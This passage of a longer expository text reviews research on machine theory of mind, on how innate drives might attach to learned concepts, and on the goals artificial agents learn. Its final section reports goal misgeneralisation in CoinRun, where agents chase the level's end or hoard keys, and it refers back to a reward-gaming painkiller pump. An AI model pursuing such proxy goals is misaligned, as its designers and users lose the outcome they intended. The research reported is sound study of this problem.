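3. The *prediction net* uses both vectors and the current scene to predict the agent's next move, which object it will take and which squares it will visit.

Training adjusts all three parts of ToMnet together to make its predictions more accurate. No part has to output an explicit belief or reward. The agents were programs that moved around 11 × 11 grids with walls and a few coloured objects. In one experiment, each agent preferred one of four objects and lost a little reward with every move. Given one of an agent's past episodes, ToMnet could broadly predict what that agent would do in a new grid.

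Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave 20% of the agents a large penalty for moving, so these agents generally took the closest object. When an agent had walked far to reach an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would choose orange again from anywhere in a new grid. When an agent had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take whatever was near next time. ToMnet had learned to treat a long walk as better evidence of a preference than a short one, as inverse planning does by accounting for the effort of walking.

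For the false-belief test, Rabinowitz and colleagues used trained networks as agents, each of which could see only the 5 × 5 squares around it. An agent had to reach a star first and then its preferred object. When it reached the star, the objects had a 10% chance of instantly swapping places. If the agent couldn't see the swap, it went on as if nothing had changed. ToMnet could see the whole grid, including the swap.

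The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 of these agents and tested it on 40 others. They also built scenes modelled on the Sally and Anne story, in which an agent saw its preferred object, had to walk away to the star, and might or might not see the swap. They report that ToMnet passed this test and had implicitly learned that agents can have false beliefs.

However, swaps had also occurred during training, so ToMnet's training data included examples of agents returning to the old place. A rule such as "agents ignore swaps more than two squares away" would be enough to predict these returns. But such a rule does not fully explain another experiment, in which Rabinowitz and colleagues report that ToMnet could also infer from behaviour what different agents could see and would therefore tend to believe. One fixed distance would not allow this.

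The researchers also trained ToMnet to predict the agents' beliefs directly. They could do this because the agents had been trained to estimate where objects were, which provided a record of each belief to compare with the prediction. Nobody has such a record for people. ToMnet also received the exact contents of each square and every move, whereas someone watching a real student must first recognise him and the trucks and work out where he is looking.

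### Beliefs inside a language model

Language models usually receive a story in which someone has already described these things. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) looked for representations of belief in two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers gave the model the story and a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", then trained linear probes on each attention head to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

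In Mistral, probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. On most heads, probes for Noor's belief did no better than guessing, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Some of these heads carried information about both what was true and what she believed. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports evidence that representations of belief become more reliable in larger models and after training to follow instructions.

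To find out whether the models used this information, Zhu and colleagues shifted the activity of the most informative heads in various directions while the model answered questions about what people like Noor believed. There were two possible answers. The table shows the percentage correct when the character saw the change, when the character missed it, and for both versions of the same story:

| Direction of the shift | Mistral: saw / missed / both | DeepSeek: saw / missed / both |
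|---|---|---|
| No shift | 95 / 33 / 31 | 73 / 47 / 37 |
| Random | 97 / 33 / 32 | 72 / 49 / 40 |
| "The character believes it" | 96 / 30 / 29 | 73 / 50 / 42 |
| Away from "it is true" | 84 / 49 / 41 | 65 / 46 / 44 |
| "The character believes it, but it is false" | 85 / 66 / 58 | 63 / 74 / 38 |

The last direction had the largest effect on stories in which the character missed the change. But a model could also improve on these by always answering that the character still believes the old facts, which would get exactly one version of each story right. In Mistral, the share of stories with exactly one correct version fell from 66% to 35%, so the shift helped it distinguish the two versions. In DeepSeek, the share rose from 46% to 61%, which suggests that the shift mainly made it favour the old facts.

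A direction found with questions about beliefs also affected the models' answers to questions about what characters would do. In stories where the character missed the change, it raised Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 40% and DeepSeek's from 48% to 57%. This is some evidence that the models use the same information for beliefs and actions, though the effect was modest.

### The lookback mechanism

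Zhu and colleagues' probes don't show how a model works out what Noor believes. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model with 80 layers, works out what characters believe. In their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to answer questions such as "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", or reply "unknown" if Bob has no way of knowing.

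The mechanism resembles a cloakroom. An attendant pins half of a numbered ticket to a coat and gives the customer the other half, and the matching numbers later lead back to the coat. A *lookback* similarly makes two copies of a piece of information. One stays beside something that the model may need later, while the other goes to the place where the model will need it. When the two match, an attention head retrieves what is stored beside the first copy. For the question about Bob's bottle, this happens twice:

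1. The model marks Bob, the bottle and beer as the first character, object and drink, and Carla, the cup and coffee as the second ones. These marks depend on order and not on names.
2. It copies the marks for Bob and the bottle to the position of the word "beer", which also holds the mark "first drink".
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, copies of their marks move to the end of the text. They match the copies stored at "beer", and the model retrieves "first drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the *binding lookback*.
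4. The model uses "first drink" to find the word with that mark and retrieves "beer". This is the *answer lookback*.

Prakash and colleagues tested each step by running the model on two stories and copying activity from one run into the other. In one story, Bob fills the bottle with beer and Carla then fills the cup with coffee. In the other, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea. Both end with a question about what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers copied the activity at the end of the second story into the same position in the first. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, because the model had already retrieved the word by then. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer".

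Nobody in either story believes that the cup contains beer, so the model can't have carried over the second story's answer. The correct mark in the second story is "first drink", which refers to beer in the first story. This is good evidence that the model stores a mark at this stage and retrieves the word only later.

Prakash and colleagues also changed the marks at the characters and objects themselves. This affected the answer only when they held the activity at the drinks fixed. Their account predicts this, because the two halves of a ticket still match if both change to the same new number.

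Other stories added that Bob could observe Carla's actions. For these, the model used a third lookback, which linked the sentence about what Bob could see to the later question. Between layers 24 and 31, changing the activity at both ends of this link changed the model's answer about Bob from "unknown" to "coffee", but changing only one end did not. Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what this lookback retrieves, but they think it is the mark of the character Bob observed.

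*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) builds on this account. It separates a slot that holds the answer from a component that determines whether the model answers from the character's belief or from reality. It does not establish whether that component is part of Prakash and colleagues' lookback. It also describes a route for asserted beliefs that fills the same slot without a lookback.

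### Belief or bookkeeping

The first two lookbacks could work without any concept of belief. A model could use them to answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?", and researchers had already found similar mechanisms in models that track which things have which properties. The third lookback is more specific, because it makes what Bob knows depend on what he could observe. But the prompt told the model that characters form beliefs only about what they do or can observe, so the model did not have to come up with this principle itself.

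Nobody in the main stories has a false belief either. Bob is right about a drink or doesn't know what it is. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in false-belief stories like the one about Noor, but they describe this evidence as preliminary. They also studied only cases the model answered correctly, and many smaller models could not do the task reliably.

A control story could test how specific the third lookback is to minds. Bob would receive a copy of Carla's order instead of being able to observe her actions, and the question would be which drinks appear on his list. If the model used the same layers and marks to answer, the mechanism would be a general way of working out who has access to which information. People may use something similar when they reason about beliefs, but the mechanism would then be weaker evidence that the model has a concept of belief.

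The three approaches start with different information:

| Approach | Information it receives | What it produces | Source of its assumptions about minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | Layout, positions and movements | Probable beliefs and desires | The researchers |
| ToMnet | Positions and movements of many agents | Predictions of what an agent will do | Training on agents' behaviour |
| Language models in these experiments | Sentences about what people did and saw | Answers about what they believe | Training on text, and partly the prompt |

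Inverse planning and ToMnet infer aspects of an agent's mind from its behaviour, while the language models keep track of beliefs in a story. Inverse planning has the most complete concept of belief, because the beliefs it attributes to an agent depend on what the agent sees and guide what the agent does. But Baker and colleagues built this structure into the program, so their work is better evidence about people than about how a machine could acquire the concept.

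ToMnet comes closest to meeting Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions for reference. Its states developed because they helped predict agents, and they carry information about what those agents will do. Interventions like those of Prakash and colleagues could show whether ToMnet has a separate state for what an agent believes and uses that state to make its predictions. If it does, the beliefs would still be those of simple programs in a grid.

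The language models have the opposite weakness. The interventions show that the models use information about characters' beliefs, but Harnad would ask what connects words such as "observe" to people looking at things.

A model that receives both text and video could provide stronger evidence. Researchers could first find the internal state that forms when the model reads that Bob can observe Carla, then show it a video in which Bob watches her fill the cup. If they copied the state from the written story into a run on a video in which Bob has his back turned, the model should predict that he will reach for the cup when he wants coffee. That result would show that the state it uses for a written account of seeing also affects its predictions about a person in a video.

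## How the brain could attach drives to learned concepts

An observer who works out that a student badly wants Mexican food could show him the way to a truck that sells it, send him in the wrong direction or ignore him. The inference is the same in each case, so something else must determine how the observer acts on it. In people, part of this motivation is probably inherited, since most of us mind when a friend is in pain and enjoy being admired. But people learn most of their concepts during their lives, including their concept of what a particular friend is feeling, so an inherited drive would have to respond to concepts that did not exist when the brain first formed.

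### A second grounding problem

Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute, who studies the brain for its relevance to AI safety, considers this a symbol grounding problem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into two parts. The *Learning Subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, begins with random connections and learns from experience. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits and contains the innate drives, such as eating when hungry and avoiding pain, which act like reward in reinforcement learning.

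According to Byrnes, the cortex learns by finding patterns in sensory input, building an enormous store of unlabelled entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Suppose an acquaintance called Rita makes a political remark implying that she thinks you are stupid. Some pattern of activity in your cortex represents the remark and its implication, and this pattern has to trigger a reaction in the Steering Subsystem. Genes can't connect the particular neurons involved to that reaction, because they contain no information about Rita. Connecting a whole region of the cortex wouldn't help either. If Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute, you may feel very different than if he says it about Fang, although the same regions probably handle both sentences.

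Saying that the brain learns the connection isn't enough either, because learning needs a signal that corrects mistakes, and nothing obvious supplies one for Rita's remark. Harnad asked how a symbol inside a system could be about a horse. Here the pattern may already be about Rita, but we still need to explain how a circuit with no information about her could respond to it. Byrnes accepts that one could avoid this problem by denying that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, but he thinks the problem has a solution.

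### Imprinting as an algorithm

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes starts with a simpler case. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to some conspicuous object and then follows it around. The object is nearly always its mother, but goslings separated from her have imprinted on other animals, boots and boxes. He suggests that this could work as follows:

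1. A crude inherited detector in the brainstem responds to anything roughly mother-like. It can't be very selective, since boots set it off.
2. During the critical period, the detector trains a predictor in the Learning Subsystem. Whenever the detector responds, the predictor adjusts its connections so that whatever the gosling is seeing produces a high "mother" score.
3. After the critical period, this training stops for good.
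4. The predictor sends its score along a fixed path to the Steering Subsystem, which rewards the gosling for being close to the object and looking at it.

A standard learning rule shows why the genes don't need to specify which neurons will represent the mother. Suppose the predictor works like a linear probe, with one weight for each visual unit. Whenever the detector responds, each weight changes by

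Δwᵢ = η × (t − y) × xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the activity of unit i, y is the predictor's output, t is the target that the detector supplies and η is the learning rate.

Suppose a boot activates units 17 and 42 at a strength of 1. All weights start at 0, so the output is 0, while the target is 1. With η = 0.25, both weights rise to 0.25 and the boot produces an output of 0.5. After two more looks, it produces 0.875. In another gosling, the same boot might activate units 5 and 80, and the rule would raise those weights instead. When the critical period ends, η drops to 0. If the real mother then appears and activates units 42 and 63, she produces an output of only 0.44, and the gosling keeps following the boot.

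The inherited part can therefore be very simple, but it doesn't guarantee the right goal. A gosling that follows a boot has the same detector, predictor and reward as one that follows its mother, but it has a different goal because of what it saw in those few hours.

Byrnes thinks this algorithm is plausible but says he hasn't read the research on imprinting closely enough to know whether it is correct. A reader of his post recalled studies by Eckhard Hess in which imprinting was stronger when goslings had to run more to keep up, which a purely visual predictor would not explain. Another reader pointed out that the gosling's brain keeps learning. If unit 42 comes to respond to something else, a predictor with fixed weights will score the wrong things. Byrnes considered letting the predictor train itself on cases it was already sure about. This might keep it accurate, or it might gradually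 make it respond to noise. Alternatively, an older goose might switch to a different mechanism, such as a desire to be with familiar geese.

A learned prediction might also override an innate reaction. Small children are often scared when a stranger picks them up. Byrnes suggests that an inherited detector for adults triggers fear unless the child's predictors indicate safety. If the stranger stays, plays and does no harm, the child relaxes. The predictors learn to associate this person with being relaxed, so the next visit is less frightening. He offers this too as an exercise and does not claim that children definitely work this way.

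### Reading someone else's feelings

A detector for faces or voices could tell the Steering Subsystem that Rita is present, but not that she is pleased or disappointed. Byrnes's solution combines four ingredients:

1. *Innate detectors.* Circuits in the brainstem respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They set off what he calls the *social attention reflex*.
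2. *Short-term predictors.* These learn which concepts tend to come before an innate reaction, and can then trigger the reaction themselves. This is why someone who is afraid of spiders also becomes tense on hearing that there is one behind him.
3. *Control of attention and learning.* The Steering Subsystem can direct attention towards or away from the body's own signals, such as a racing heart. It can also switch a predictor's learning on and off.
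4. *Brief empathetic readouts.* For a fraction of a second, the Steering Subsystem treats the output of certain predictors as information about how another person feels. Byrnes calls this a *transient empathetic simulation*.

The last two ingredients matter most. A girl might learn from her own experience that she tends to smile when she feels pleasure. While she attends to her own feelings, her concept of pleasure is active when she feels it, so a predictor can learn to connect the concept with the innate pleasure signal. Byrnes compares this predictor to a linear probe too, because both find a known quantity among unlabelled patterns.

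Later she sees her friend Zoe smile. The social attention reflex briefly turns her attention away from her own body, so her concepts of feelings don't have to match what she feels. Zoe's smile activates the concept of smiling, which activates the concept of pleasure, and the predictor responds. A gate that opens only during the reflex passes this response on as a sign that someone else feels pleasure. The girl doesn't need to imagine being Zoe or feel much pleasure herself.

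The predictor has to stop learning at such moments, or it would gradually lose the connection. Suppose it has a weight of 1 on the concept of pain, and seeing a friend in pain activates the concept at 0.4. The predictor outputs 0.4, but the observer is not in pain, so the target is 0. With a learning rate of 0.25, the rule above would reduce the weight to 0.96. After 20 such moments, the weight would be 0.44 if the observer felt no pain in between. If the learning rate is 0 whenever attention is away from the body, the weight stays at 1.

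One reader objected that "she's happy" may resemble the thought "I'm happy" without resembling the experience of happiness. If so, a predictor trained on the experience would not respond to the thought. Byrnes answered that people learn links between their own feelings and the outward signs of them, and can then use those links to get from the signs to the feelings. This is reasonable, but his account requires more than a link between concepts. The thought about someone else must activate enough of the same neurons as the experience to trigger the predictor, and only brain measurements can show whether it does.

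The reader also suggested that people might have evolved direct reactions to facial expressions, including ones too brief to notice. Byrnes thinks this can't be the main explanation, since blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He also argues that people easily notice other things that trigger innate reactions, such as bad smells and sudden noises.

If his account is correct, innate social reactions can respond directly to what someone seems to feel, but not to what that person sees or believes. The Steering Subsystem has signals for pain and arousal but none for saxophones, so it couldn't use the information that Zoe is looking at one. The learned part of the brain would have to work out what she sees and believes, and this would affect the inherited drives only through conclusions about her feelings.

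### Compassion and spite

Byrnes proposes that one circuit uses these readouts to produce both compassion and spite. It combines how the other person seems to feel with whether that person is a friend or an enemy, and with how much seems to be at stake. A simplified formula for the reward would be

r = a × f × p,

where p is the pleasure (positive) or displeasure (negative) that the other person seems to feel, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is the observer's own arousal, which is higher when more is at stake. With invented numbers:

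| Other person | f | a | p | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, upset | 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Boss, upset | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Rival, upset | −1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rival, pleased | −1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The observer correctly recognizes that the boss and the rival are equally upset, but finds one person's distress unpleasant and the other's enjoyable only because f has a different sign for each. Similarly, reversing the sign of the output to the painkiller pump would make the pump increase pain. Byrnes thinks f depends partly on experience. For example, a hungry person will tend to see someone who often brings them food as a friend.

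Byrnes argues that the same circuit also makes people want to be liked. The social attention reflex is especially strong when someone makes eye contact or starts a conversation, when that person is usually thinking about the observer. The circuit therefore mostly rewards the observer for other people's pleasure when that pleasure is about the observer. A person who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly notices people at the edge of his vision should end up caring more about admiration than about others' welfare. Byrnes guesses that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, have a stronger drive for status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked this.

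A similar circuit could reward signs that someone else is afraid or submissive, which would give people a drive to be feared. Envy is a less clear case. Byrnes once used it as his main example of a social instinct, but he now suspects it may only be frustrated desire. A child who sees another child with a juice box may feel much the same as one who finds that the shop has run out of them.

Byrnes is less confident about the later parts of his account. He calls the division of the brain, the innate detectors and the short-term predictors "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and learning and about the empathetic readouts. He describes the specific circuits, including the one for compassion and spite, as much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". In May 2026 he rewrote the part from the third ingredient to the start of the compassion circuit, partly to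 correct errors. These are one researcher's judgments of his own account, and even the parts he is sure of include the disputed claim that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch.

### Can genes refer to learned concepts?

The AI researcher Alex Turner drew a more sweeping conclusion from the same problem in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. They could reward it according to how many trees it believes there are, but before training they can't know which parts of its network will represent trees. Turner argues that genes are in the same position with a concept such as death. They can build a circuit that responds to a cute face, because signals from the eye arrive at predictable places, but not one that detects when someone is thinking about death, family, social status or cheating on a partner.

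He presents three possibilities, of which at least one must be true:

1. The genome overcomes this problem, and engineers could overcome it for AI too.
2. The genome overcomes it in a way that engineers can't copy.
3. The genome can't directly refer to most of the interesting concepts and events in a human mind.

Turner favours the third. He infers that fairly simple inherited circuits and learning rules produce complicated human values and biases through experience.

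Turner argues that an inherited circuit couldn't rely on concepts forming in much the same place in everyone, for instance at a regular distance from the areas that detect edges and shapes. His evidence is people who are blind from birth. Their brains develop very different functional areas, so a circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would find something else there. Yet blind people care about others, so the circuit either doesn't exist or isn't an important reason why people care. This is a good argument against fixed locations, but it doesn't affect a predictor like the gosling's, which can find a concept wherever it forms.

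Another proposal is that genes could pick out a concept by examples. They might specify a few features of trees, and the developed brain could then connect the circuit to whichever neurons respond most strongly to all of them. Death might be specified as whatever follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and ends a creature's ability to act. However, people also have to learn about illness, dreamless sleep and the ability to act. Children often need to be told that death isn't a long sleep, and people may fear it simply because it would end everything else they value. Examples work better for things that a simple detector can recognise. A circuit could store the face that a baby sees most often and treat it as family, but it would then respond to a face and not to the concept of a family.

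Another critic of Turner's essay argued that evolution produced many circuits for controlling the body before there was a cortex, then connected the newer areas to them through signals from inside the body. On this view, the cortex learns partly by predicting those signals, so its concepts are tied to the old circuits from the start. For example, the thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off bodily fear. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this mechanism and expected it to operate to some extent, but he asked for evidence that it gave the genome access to *abstract* concepts.

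Byrnes's empathetic readout is a more detailed version of the same idea. It explains how inherited circuits could respond to another person's pain, though they would still have access to concepts such as promises or social status only through feelings. Whether this counts against Turner depends on what he means by "directly". The genes specify a procedure for finding the neurons that represent pain, without specifying which neurons those are. If the procedure works, engineers might be able to copy it, which would support Turner's first possibility for a small number of concepts.

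Turner first put the chance that the genome accesses several interesting mental events at about 4%. He raised it to 8% after talking to another researcher, Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3%, partly because of Daniel Lehrman's critique of the ethologist Konrad Lorenz. Lorenz had attributed chicks' pecking to an innate tendency, but Lehrman pointed to research that traced it back to movements inside the egg. Lehrman argued that calling a behaviour innate can stop people from investigating how it develops. The development of Byrnes's innate detectors also needs an explanation.

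### What heritability shows

Twin studies find that differences in values are partly heritable, which seems to contradict the claim that values are inaccessible to the genome. Heritability is the share of the differences within a population that goes with genetic differences:

h² = V_G / V_P,

where V_G is the genetic variance in a trait and V_P is its total variance. If the genetic variance is 4 and the environment adds 6, heritability is 4/10, or 40%. If everyone then grows up in more similar conditions and the environment adds only 2, heritability rises to 4/6, or 67%, although nobody's genes have changed.

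We can therefore infer little about how genes affect a trait from its heritability. Genes cause people to have two feet, but the heritability of foot number is close to zero because nearly everyone with fewer lost one through an accident or illness. Conversely, a value can be heritable without any gene for the concept behind it. For instance, genes might make one person more sensitive to disapproval, and years of experience could turn this sensitivity into more conventional political opinions. This would be consistent with Turner's view, because the genes would affect the drive and the person would still learn the concepts.

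The evidence on heritability shows that genetic differences have some influence on adult values. It also makes sense to ask what evolutionary purpose a value serves before knowing which circuit produces it, as biologists do with other traits. Some critics argue that genes build hearts and eyes without first examining a finished one, so they could build complex values in the same way. But a heart develops in a predictable place with a predictable structure, whereas a circuit for loyalty to one's family would have to connect with whatever neurons came to represent those particular people.

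### What biologists have established

Good evidence from rodents supports the idea that inherited circuits in the hypothalamus can control social behaviour. Activating certain cells there can make a mouse attack. Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Mei and colleagues of how the hypothalamus controls innate social behaviour, and a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues of a hypothalamic circuit related to loneliness. The evidence on people is much weaker. Byrnes quotes the neuroscientist Cornelius Gross, who points out that the human hypothalamus is too small to see easily in brain scans.

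Some evidence suggests that people also inherit a detector for faces. Newborn babies tend to look towards simple face-like patterns, and research announced by Lancaster University in 2017 suggests that this preference begins before birth, when a baby can't yet have seen a face. This supports the first of Byrnes's ingredients. But a newborn could have this preference without having a concept of a person, just as a gosling can become attached to a boot without having a concept of a mother.

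Rats also help each other in flexible ways. Byrnes cites Márquez and colleagues (2015), who found that rats choose an arm of a maze that benefits another rat, and Bartal and colleagues (2014), who found that rats free a trapped rat only if they are friendly towards it. He acknowledges that neither result requires an empathetic readout, since a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He also knows of no clear evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike, beyond fixed patterns of threat and attack. If they don't, they might have a circuit for compassion without one for spite.

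Byrnes's evidence for an innate drive to be liked comes mostly from everyday life. Children want admiration from an early age, even when it brings them nothing else. Adults would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admires them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for them. Byrnes also thinks the desire exists in all cultures but varies greatly between individuals, as sensitivity to pain does. These observations fit an innate drive, but learning could explain some of them. A child who has often received attention and treats from admiring adults might come to enjoy admiration for its own sake.

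*Central questions for social neuroscience research* (2026), an editorial in *The Journal of Neuroscience*, describes how social states divide into innate and learned parts as a question researchers are only beginning to answer. The gate, the readout and the change of sign between friend and enemy remain hypotheses, and Byrnes doesn't know which cells would carry them out. He suggests finding a face detector in the brainstem and then testing the cells it sends signals to. A later experiment could switch off the supposed readout in an animal that both helps its friends and actively harms its enemies. If one circuit produces both behaviours, both should weaken, but the animal should still recognise friends and enemies. If only helping weakened, compassion and spite would need separate explanations.

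### Prediction and drives

In Byrnes's account, a person acquires the concept of someone else's pain by learning to predict the world, and the Steering Subsystem determines whether the person wants to prevent that pain, ignores it or enjoys it. Byrnes writes that social instincts "span the range from kind to cruel", and suspects that nearly all of them involve these brief readouts.

He distinguishes these from ordinary empathy, in which a person shares the other's feeling for longer. He thinks sustained empathy favours helping, because the other person's distress also distresses the observer. But the observer can also end their own distress by staying away, as people sometimes do when they burn out in jobs with traumatised patients.

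Byrnes argues that a drive can make the concept of a friend's pain unpleasant without causing the brain to lose the concept. The brain's model of the world learns from its prediction errors, separately from learning based on reward, so people can't drop a belief just because it hurts. They can look away, avoid a miserable friend or talk themselves into a more comfortable view, but doing so has only indirect and limited effects on what they believe.

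*Asterisk*'s "The sweet lesson of neuroscience" makes a similar division. It holds that a learning machine can learn almost anything, while the steering system determines what it has to learn. Byrnes is interested in the subject because someone might build an AI that learns as the brain does, and its designers would then need to supply the drives. He wants to understand how people come to care about each other's welfare, but he doesn't necessarily want such an AI to seek status as people do.

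Byrnes's account isn't independent evidence that concepts and goals have separate sources, because he assumes the separation when he divides the brain in two. But it does show that they could be separate, since a few simple circuits could in principle attach either care or cruelty to the same learned concept. The account is harder to apply to language models. Pretraining resembles the way Byrnes thinks the cortex learns, but the training text comes from people who already have drives, and a model that learns to predict what they write may also learn to act as if it had those drives.

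## Experiments on the goals that artificial agents learn

Artificial agents allow comparisons that are impossible with children, since nobody can raise the same child twice with different innate drives. Researchers can choose an agent's reward, change one detail of its training and then test what it pursues in a new situation. Most of these experiments use small simulated worlds, where the researchers know exactly what the agent observed and what earned it a reward.

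### Goals made out of sentences

The simulated agents and robots that learned to follow instructions got their tasks from people. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) built an agent called IMAGINE that sets its own tasks. It acts in a flat world that contains three objects at a time, drawn from 32 types such as dogs, cacti and sofas. It can move, pick things up, and make animals grow by bringing them food or water. Plants grow only with water.

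The world gives IMAGINE no reward. Instead, a program that plays the part of a caregiver describes what the agent has achieved at the end of each episode, in short sentences such as "grasp red cat". The agent turns these sentences into a reward function as follows:

1. It stores the final scene as a positive example of every sentence the caregiver used, and as a negative example of every other sentence it knows.
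2. It trains a classifier on these examples to judge whether a sentence fits a scene.
3. It picks a sentence as its goal, acts, and gets a reward if the classifier judges that the sentence fits the result.

By itself, the classifier only recognises outcomes, like the pain detector whose output went to a printer. Colas and colleagues used its output as the reward, so it affects what the agent does.

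IMAGINE invents goals by swapping words. If it has learned "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so from "grasp green tree" it can form "grow green tree". Slightly more than half of the goals it invented, such as "grow red lamp", could not be achieved.

Colas and colleagues tested the agents on achievable goals that the caregiver had never described. Agents that invented their own goals succeeded at 76% of these on average, compared with 51% for agents that didn't. The agents that invented goals also tried more of the interactions that the world allowed. Growing plants is the clearest example, because the caregiver had only described growing animals. At first the agents brought plants food and water equally often. Once they began setting themselves the goal of growing plants, they brought more water, because the classifier rewarded them only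 when water had made the plant grow. Inventing goals from random words did not improve success on the test, so the gain came from recombining words sensibly.

The gain also depended on using a network that processed each object separately. When the network processed the whole scene at once, the success rate was 15% with invented goals and 17% without them. The researchers therefore built in the assumption that the world consists of objects with shared properties.

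*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) describes IMAGINE as first adopting its social partner's goals and then going beyond them. (*Autotelic* agents set their own goals.) But the agent cannot judge whether a goal is worth pursuing. It even tried to grow furniture by bringing supplies to it, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child feeding a doll. If the social partner's sentences had included "hurt red dog", IMAGINE would have adopted that goal too.

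### Language models as task setters

Newer agents use a language model in place of IMAGINE's caregiver and word-swapping rule. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for 3D virtual worlds that practises with help from Gemini, Google's language model. Gemini proposes tasks that the agent could probably carry out from where it is, then scores the attempts, and training on the scored attempts improves the agent. *MAGELLAN* (2025) addresses how to choose which goals to practise. Its agent estimates how much its success at each goal has changed and favours goals with large changes. For example, it would choose a task where its success had risen from 20% to 50% over one where it had stayed at 95%. Both methods select goals based on what the agent can learn, without accounting for whether anyone would benefit.

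Without such a criterion, the goals seem to come largely from the model's training text and its prompt. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, let a small language model choose its own programming tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers, all common exercises in training data. It explored nearby files only if the prompt encouraged this. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it complied in the next run but didn't save the request, so the effect soon disappeared.

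A much stronger model produced more varied goals. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no task. The agents climbed hills, built towers, bowled a rock at cubes and laid out constellations. One agent threw a ring into the sea and built a heart in memory of it. These agents later did generally better than new ones on four tasks, such as building a tall tower. A file in each agent's workspace described it as curious and easily bored, which partly shaped its goals.

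Bowling and memorials are human ideas, but these goals were not human-relevant in the sense used here, because nobody else was on the island for the agents to help or harm. Cloos and colleagues' software also supports several agents in one world, so researchers could add a character who needs the ring and see whether an agent without a task gives it up.

### A coin at the end of the level

Even when people choose the goal and reward it correctly, an agent may learn a different one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gives a reward. During training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a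 random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This failure is more worrying than getting stuck, since a stuck agent would not be working towards a different goal.

The training reward couldn't separate the two goals. Let R be a reward for reaching the coin and R′ a reward for reaching the right-hand end. In every training level the coin was at the end, so

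R(τ) = R′(τ)

for every course of play τ that the agent could follow. Training changes the network only in response to reward, so it would have made exactly the same changes with R′ as with R. More training on the same levels would not have helped. Which goal the agent learned depended on what the network found easier to learn, and moving right was apparently easier than looking for a coin.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and measured how often the agent got the coin in 50,000 test levels:

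| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, sometimes jumping, at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal that a person picked | 71.70% |

A score of 59% shows little success, because an agent that has learned nothing about coins does almost as well by often running into them on its way. The last two agents used a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. The method analyzed unrewarded play in 50 of the new levels and produced two candidate goals, which amounted to reaching the end and reaching the coin. A person then looked at one picture for each goal and chose the coin.

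The person's choice supplied the information that the original reward lacked, although Armstrong and colleagues describe the method as needing no new reward information. The final agent also got extra practice on levels with moved coins, which may account for some of its improvement. Even so, the result separates the two steps well, because the method could represent both goals and a single choice between two pictures determined which one the agent then trained to pursue.

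It is unclear whether Langosco and colleagues' agent had learned to recognise coins at all, since it never needed to. In another of their experiments, a failure to recognise the rewarded object cannot explain the agent's behaviour. The agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It had come to pursue keys for their own sake, even though it could recognise chests and knew how to open them.

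This failure differs from that of the painkiller pump, which could earn a high reward by paralysing a patient's face because its reward measured the wrong thing. Here, the designers rewarded what they wanted, the coin and the chests, and the agents missed out on reward by pursuing something else.

Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the CoinRun agent had learned different goals. The *actor* chooses movements, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, away from the place the critic rated highest, so a prediction based on the critic's apparent goal would have been wrong.

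### When agents learn the intended goal

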